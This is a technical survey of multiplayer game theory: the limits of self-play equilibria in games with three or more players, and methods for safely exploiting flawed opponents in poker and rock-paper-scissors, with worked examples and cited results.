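Suppose all three players choose heads or tails with equal probability. For any one player, the other two choose different sides half the time, which puts this player in the majority and earns 1. The rest of the time the other two agree, and this player either matches them and gets 0 or is the odd one out and loses 2, for an average of −1. The player's overall average is 0 whether they pick heads or tails. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the three even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium worth 0 to everyone.

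If the other two players always play heads, the player who mixes evenly is the odd one out in half the games and loses 1 per game on average, while each opponent wins 0.5. Neither opponent could do this alone, because always playing heads against two players who mix evenly earns 0 on average.

No strategy can guarantee an average payoff above −1 per game. A player who chooses heads with probability p loses an average of 2(1 − p) per game if both opponents always play heads, and 2p if both always play tails. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

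Learning during play doesn't restore the protection. In a two-player zero-sum game, a no-regret learner's average payoff stays close to the game value or above it, but this guarantee doesn't hold with more players. Two opponents can agree on a random side before each round and both play it. Always playing heads then loses 1 per round on average, and so does always playing tails. A learner that loses 1 per round therefore has no regret, because it does as well as either fixed choice.

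### What no-regret self-play reaches

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. With more players, or with payoffs that aren't zero-sum, the general guarantee is only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, define this as a probability distribution over everyone's combined actions. It must leave no player better off choosing one action beforehand and sticking to it while the others follow the distribution. If μ is the distribution and E the average under it, then for every player i and every action a′

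E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)]

where a is everyone's actions and a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except i. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently.

If μ is the record of joint play over a training run, the amount by which player i would have done better with a′ is exactly i's average regret for not always playing a′. The largest average regret of any player therefore limits how far the record is from a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states.

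But the record describes what the players did together, while a deployed program has only its own average strategy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where this difference matters a great deal. Two players play rock-paper-scissors, but each loses 6 in a tie. Half the time one plays scissors and the other paper, and half the time the roles are reversed, so each averages 0. If one player switched to a fixed move while the other played as before, rock would also average 0, paper −3.5 and scissors −2.5. No fixed move does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

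If the players draw independently from their averages, each plays paper or scissors with equal probability. They tie in half the games, and each loses an average of 3 points per game, while either could average 0 by switching to rock. Adding a third player who has no moves and collects the 12 points lost in each tie would make this a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

Faster algorithms reach the same kind of equilibrium sooner. Soleymani and Piliouras proved that with their learning rule, no player's total regret exceeds 96√n(2 + log d), where n is the number of players, d is the largest number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For three players with two actions each, the limit is about 450, so after 100,000 rounds the players' average joint play is within about 0.0045 of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The theorem does not limit how far the players' separate average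 strategies are from equilibrium.

### Separate runs and incompatible equilibria

Even when self-play finds a Nash equilibrium, the other players may have found a different one. In the coin game, all heads and all tails are both equilibria, because a player who changes alone pays 2. A player trained to play heads therefore loses 2 per game to two players trained to play tails, although all three use equilibrium strategies. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because strategies from different equilibria also form an equilibrium when combined.

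In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran self-play on the same game at half the stakes. Of 100 runs, 52% settled on one side and 48% on the other. Against two opponents who chose the second side 51% of the time, a strategy that had settled on the first side lost 0.01 per game. Starting self-play from a copy of the opponents' strategy didn't help, because the runs still split 48% to 52%. A no-regret learner trained against these opponents always chose the second side and won 0.01 per game. But all these strategies, including the no-regret learner's, lost 1 per game, the most possible at these stakes, to opponents who both played the opposite side.

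An equilibrium strategy can lose even when a game has only one equilibrium. In a 30-player game that Ge and colleagues designed, self-play always reached the same equilibrium, where everyone plays action C. C is the best of the three actions when few players choose A, but the worst when more than a fifth do. Against opponents who chose A about 40% of the time, the equilibrium strategy lost 12.67 per game, while a learner trained against those opponents won 1.

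In cooperative games, incompatible equilibria are different conventions. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, tested a tiny version of the card game Hanabi. Player 1 alone sees which of two hands was dealt and sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 must then each name the hand, and everyone gets 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, as long as everyone agrees. They ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) 30 times from different random starting points, and CFR learned each convention in some of the runs. When they mixed players from different runs, the loss was about 1, the whole value of the game.

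### Games that nearly split into pairs

Self-play has nevertheless produced programs that beat professionals at multiplayer poker, though nothing guaranteed this. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that could explain it. They measure a strategy's vulnerability, which is its payoff in self-play minus its payoff against the opponents that are worst for it. These opponents may all change strategy at once, but they randomise independently. In the coin game, the even mixture has a vulnerability of 1.

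Their starting point is the polymatrix game, in which every pair of players plays a separate two-player game and each player uses one strategy in all of its games. A player's payoff is the sum:

uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The game is constant-sum if the two payoffs in each pair always add up to the same number. Li and Huang (2026) give a card game as an example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*. Three players each get a card and either bet or check. Each pair then compares cards for a side pot of 2 if both bet, 1 if one did and 0 if neither did. Ordinary poker has one shared pot, so what a player wins from one opponent can depend on what another opponent did.

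In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the average strategies from no-regret self-play do form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, so a fixed action earns the same against the opponents' joint record as against their average strategies played independently. If every player's average regret is at most ε, a best response to the averages earns at most ε more than the player earned in training. The players' payoffs add up to the same constant in training and when everyone plays their averages, so the n players' gains from switching from their averages to best responses add up to at most nε. No player's gain is negative, so none exceeds nε.

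Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee safety in games with more than two players, as MacQueen and Wright show with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. A relaxed player 0 loses β to each attacker, and a defending one loses nothing. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 1 loses β to player 2, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out. The players are in equilibrium when 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes, because an attacker who switched to player 0 would win β from player 0 but lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch at once, player 0 loses 2β.

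The weakness shows up in the game between players 0 and 1 alone, where player 1 could gain β by attacking. MacQueen and Wright call a polymatrix game subgame stable if every near-equilibrium of the whole game is also a near-equilibrium in each pair, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount γ by deviating there.

Their theorem covers games that only approximately have this form. It requires a constant-sum polymatrix game whose payoffs are within δ of the real ones, for every player and every combination of deterministic strategies. In that polymatrix game, whenever no player can gain more than 2nδ by changing alone, no player may be able to gain more than γ in any single pair. If both conditions hold, and self-play has reached a coarse correlated equilibrium, then each player's average strategy satisfies

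vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

Each of the n − 1 opponents can take at most γ in its own pair, and they can't take more by acting together because each controls a separate part of the sum. The bound includes 2δ because the approximation can be off by δ in both the self-play payoff and the payoff against the worst opponents. In Offense-Defense, δ is 0 and γ is at least β, so the bound is at least 2β, the amount player 0 loses.

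A test that Li and Huang use for poker shows that the coin game doesn't split into two-player games. When player 3 plays heads in a polymatrix game, player 3's payoff is one number that depends on player 1's choice plus another that depends on player 2's. The payoff when players 1 and 2 both play heads, minus the payoffs for the two mixed cases, plus the payoff when both play tails, is therefore 0. In the coin game it is 0 − 1 − 1 + (−2) = −4. Bringing this to 0 requires changing the four payoffs by at least 4 in total, so at least one must change by 1 or more, and δ is at least 1.

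The constant-sum condition makes the fit worse. Because the coin game treats all players and both sides of the coin alike, at least one of the closest constant-sum polymatrix games does too, and such a game must give every player the same fixed payoff whatever they do. The best fixed payoff is −0.5, which differs by 1.5 from the coin game's payoffs of 1 and −2. The bound is then at least 3, the full range of payoffs in the game, so it guarantees nothing.

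### Does poker split into pairs?

MacQueen and Wright trained CFR+ on three-player Leduc poker 900 times from slightly different random starting points and divided the resulting strategies into 30 sets of 30. For each set, they fitted a constant-sum polymatrix game to the payoffs from all match-ups within the set. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026 per hand. The bounds were 1.9 to 3.1 times the largest loss that any strategy in the set suffered, so those largest losses were around 0.01. In the tiny Hanabi game, δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0, which gives a bound of 1, equal to the actual loss.

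These results concern opponents that trained with the same algorithm, but an exploiter needn't play anything like a CFR+ strategy. For opponents that did train with the same algorithm, MacQueen and Wright proved a local version of their theorem, which requires the game to split approximately only for the strategies that self-play produces. They fitted this split to the same match-ups whose losses it was meant to bound, so the fit explains why the strategies are compatible more than it predicts that they will be.

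MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, found an average δ of 0.0037 among strategies that CFR learned in three-player Kuhn poker. But Li and Huang showed that δ is at least 1 over the whole game, where the largest payoff is 4. The bound against arbitrary opponents is therefore at least 2, which is too weak to be useful. In three-player Goofspiel, a bidding game, played with hidden bids, δ was about half the largest payoff with either three or four prizes.

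One reason for the difference may be that sensible players avoid the actions that tie three players' payoffs together. In Bad Card, MacQueen and Wright's example, one of three players gets a losing card and may call, and the other two can then call or fold. The player with the bad card wins only if both of the others fold, so its payoff can't be split into separate payoffs against each opponent. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and without that option the game splits exactly. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits, but hold'em is too large for them to check.

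CFR also comes close to Nash equilibria in these small games. In MacQueen and Wright's 30 runs on three-player Leduc, no player could gain more than 0.017 by changing strategy alone after 10,000 iterations, although earlier work had reported 0.130. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that earlier researchers got this figure down to 0.0045 in three-player Kuhn. But three-player Kuhn has infinitely many equilibria, and a small gain from changing strategy alone doesn't limit what two opponents can do by changing together.

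Li and Huang's own method has the same limit. Strong poker programs compute a strategy in advance and refine it during play. This can be done safely with two players because whatever an opponent gains, the program loses. With three players, a refinement can move payoff from one opponent to the other without changing the program's own, which gives the harmed opponent a reason to change strategy. When Li and Huang tested a standard refinement method, the largest gain available to a player who changes strategy alone rose by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc poker.

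Their remedy is to calculate an upper limit on this increase after each refinement and keep the old strategy if the limit is too high. This check rejected every harmful refinement and accepted 41% of all refinements in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc poker. But it considers only one player changing strategy at a time. In the coin game, three players who each mix evenly would pass the check, but any one of them would lose 1 per game if the other two switched to heads.

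## What equilibrium play gives up against a flawed opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, but it can win much less than is possible against a flawed opponent. Exploiters usually have weaknesses of their own. The Go adversary that beat KataGo lost to most amateurs, and a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper to beat someone fond of rock would lose every round to scissors. A fixed equilibrium strategy never adapts to punish such a player, because it uses the same probabilities against everyone.

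Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated what equilibrium play earns from several flawed opponents in Kuhn poker. Three of them show the range, in chips per hand averaged over both seats:

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| AlwaysBetQueens | 0.1656 | 0.217 |
| Maniac | 0 | 0.25 |
| Nit | 0 | 0.25 |

How much profit equilibrium play gives up depends on the kind of mistake the opponent makes. AlwaysBetQueens folds the king, the highest card, 40% of the time when facing a bet. That loses chips against anyone who bets, so the equilibrium strategy collects most of the available profit without adapting.

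Nit bets and calls only with a king, so it always folds a queen to a bet. In the equilibrium that Murgoci and colleagues used, the first player bets every king and a third of its jacks. A queen facing that bet is ahead one time in four, so calling has an expected value of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding. Nit therefore loses nothing by folding queens against equilibrium play. The best response to Nit would bluff with every jack, but a player who always does that loses to opponents who call more often.

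### Buying winnings with risk

In rock-paper-scissors, we can calculate how much risk a given profit requires. Against the earlier player, who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns an average of 0.25 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Earns per round | Most it can lose per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
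| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (blend) | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 (always paper) | 1/4 | 1 |

The blend plays the equilibrium strategy in two thirds of rounds and paper in the rest. The strategy that never plays scissors earns twice as much at the same risk, because the blend plays scissors, the worst move against this opponent, in two ninths of rounds. Rock breaks even on average and guards against an opponent who switches to scissors.

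A strategy with a risk of 1/3 can earn at most 1/6. Let r, p and s be its probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays scissors wins p − r per round, and one who always plays paper wins r − s, so neither difference can exceed 1/3. Their sum, p − s, is then at most 2/3, and the strategy earns a quarter of that sum. Raising the risk from 1/3 to 1 adds only 1/12 to the winnings.

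Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such compromises, the restricted Nash response. It works as follows:

1. Build a model of the opponent, for example from the frequencies of its past actions.
2. Change the game so that, with probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise it plays freely. The player doesn't see which case applies.
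3. Find an equilibrium of the changed game. The player's half of it is the restricted Nash response.

With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the resulting strategy plays all three moves equally often for p below 2/3, plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 of the time for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always plays paper above that.

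Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. Suppose the response has exploitability ε. In the hands of the changed game where the opponent is free, the opponent plays the strategy that hurts the response most, so the player gets the game value minus ε. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε would do at least as well in those hands. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the changed game overall, and the restricted Nash response would not be a best response.

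They tested the method in two-player limit hold'em against several poker programs. One of these, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploitative player. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
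| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |

Johanson and colleagues chose p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100, measured in a simplified version of the game. The best response won far more from A60 than the restricted response did, but it lost to all seven other programs. A60, though a very weak player, beat the best responses they had computed against the other programs.

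### Risking only what the opponent has lost

A restricted response carries its risk for as long as the player uses it. The player could instead adjust the permitted risk according to how well it is doing. McCracken and Bowling (2004) developed this idea in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, using programs from a rock-paper-scissors tournament. The equilibrium player, which chose its moves at random, came 20th of 25 because it roughly broke even with everyone while its rivals scored heavily against the weak entrants.

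Their method keeps a limit ε on how much the player may lose on average in the next round. In each round, the player:

1. picks the strategy that its model of the opponent rates highest among those that can lose at most ε;
2. sees the opponent's move and works out what the chosen strategy earns against that move on average;
3. adds this amount, minus the game value, to ε, along with a small allowance of 1/t in round t.

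Using the average in step 2 keeps a lucky draw from counting as a real gain. If an opponent always took the maximum, ε would fall back to the latest allowance after every round, so the player's total expected loss can't exceed the sum of the allowances. That sum is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the method can lose a little in a match of fixed length.

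McCracken and Bowling applied this limit to each of the 24 other entrants. Fifteen scored significantly better and none significantly worse. RussRocker4 lost 519 points per match to the tournament's winner without the limit and 14 with it. It still beat the weakest entrants by about as much as before. The strongest programs gained almost nothing from the limit because they rarely lost.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm removed the allowance in 2015 with safe exploitation methods that risk only "gifts". An opponent gives a gift when its play is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy, so that an equilibrium player could have earned more than the game value. The player starts with equilibrium play and deviates only once the gifts it has received cover what the deviation could lose, so its expected total never falls below the game value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium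 Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains and extends these methods.

This protection limits how much a player can win from a flawed opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy does equally well against the even mixture. A player who follows these methods therefore never profits from the rock-heavy opponent. Nit and Maniac give no gifts either, since each of their actions also appears in some equilibrium strategy. AlwaysBetQueens gives one whenever it folds a king to a bet. Over 100 hands, equilibrium play earns about 17 chips from it, and the player could then risk some of those chips to earn more.

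Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts with, and measure gifts against that payoff. An agent can then adapt without doing worse than its starting strategy's worst case. If an exploiter could win 0.06 per hand against that strategy, the guarantee still allows the agent to lose 0.06 per hand.

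### Networks that learn to adapt

AlphaExploitem, one of two recent poker agents that learn to adapt from experience, uses a transformer network that takes the record of earlier hands against the same opponent as input. It trains against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider set of old versions, and hand-written flawed players such as Nit and Maniac.

In Kuhn poker, AlphaExploitem won about 0.38 chips per hand from the flawed players it had trained against. Equilibrium play wins 0.079 from the same players, and perfect best responses would average about 0.41. Against flawed players it had not trained against, AlphaExploitem won 0.10, compared with 0.038 for equilibrium play. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings from the familiar players fell to 0.09, so most of those winnings came from adapting. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did slightly worse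 than an equilibrium strategy would. None of the opponents in these tests tried to exploit AlphaExploitem. Nearly all the flawed players kept a fixed strategy, and the one exception switched styles every 50 hands regardless of what AlphaExploitem did.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a network to model its opponents before training it to exploit them, and tests it in Leduc hold'em. In the first phase, the network plays an equilibrium strategy and learns to predict its opponents' actions. It then trains on a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The equilibrium strategy has a weight of 0.35 when the opponent has no weaknesses, and this weight falls to zero for opponents whose exploitability is 0.40 big blinds per hand or more.

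Against twelve new opponents, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did with the same deals. Most of this gain came from one very aggressive opponent, against which it earned 0.821 more. It did better than the equilibrium player against eight opponents and worse against four. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against a player who called slightly too often, probably because StratFormer bluffed too much.

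Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 0.05 more than the equilibrium player against an equilibrium opponent. But no match result can establish safety. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper does as well as equilibrium play against an equilibrium opponent, even though it loses every round to scissors. Measuring the risk requires a best response to StratFormer, and the paper doesn't report one.

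### Opponents who feign weakness

The main objection to adapting is that the opponent may be faking its weakness. Against a player who mixes evenly, an opponent can play rock half the time without lowering its expected score. It can do this for a hundred rounds, until the player switches to always playing paper, and then win every round with scissors. PHC-Exploiter used a decoy of this kind against learning algorithms. StratFormer is probably vulnerable to such decoys because it learned in training to be least cautious against the opponents that look weakest.

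The safe methods limit how much an opponent can win by feigning weakness, without trying to detect whether the weakness is real. Against the 1/3, 2/3, 0 strategy, the opponent wins at most 1/3 per round instead of 1. Under McCracken and Bowling's rule, it can win back what it lost while pretending, plus the small allowance. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, it must give away at least as much as it can later win.

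Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed limit per hand and check it before every change of strategy. Their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, works in four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in twelve groups of similar situations and keeps a margin of error for each frequency.
2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if it differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than 0.10 even after allowing for that margin. The chance of ever flagging an opponent who has no such weakness is at most 5%.
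3. It models the opponent using the smallest deviation that fits the evidence and computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each candidate and plays one only if the result is at most 0.15 chips per hand.

Because the last step doesn't depend on the model, a wrong model can reduce winnings but can't raise the risk above the limit. They tested the method in a version of Leduc hold'em against 24 flawed opponents, with 800 hands per match:

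| Method | Average gain over equilibrium, late in the match | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect best response | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The half-and-half mixture earned slightly more but carried almost fourteen times the risk. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing in a full best response is an inefficient way to deviate from equilibrium.

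Li and Huang also tested the trap. One opponent showed a major weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response to the agent's current strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without the limit lost 1.25. Another opponent played a new best response every time the agent changed strategy. The agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, compared with an average loss of 1.79 without the limit.

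These losses are small, but the guarantee differs from Ganzfried and Sandholm's. A patient opponent could in principle win up to 0.15 per hand indefinitely, because the limit doesn't tighten as the agent loses more. In return, the agent can profit from opponents who give no gifts.

Caution also makes the method slow to exploit opponents. It exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents and won less than a fifth of what best responses would have won. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations, but 800 hands provide only tens per group. Against twelve opponents whose mistakes were small but widespread, the method found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, a best response would win at least 1.3 chips per hand from three opponents that made rare but large mistakes,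 but the method won nothing from them in 800 hands.

The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc but isn't practical in full-size no-limit poker, where even the starting strategy has weaknesses that nobody can measure exactly. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the usual definition of safety is too strict because even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.
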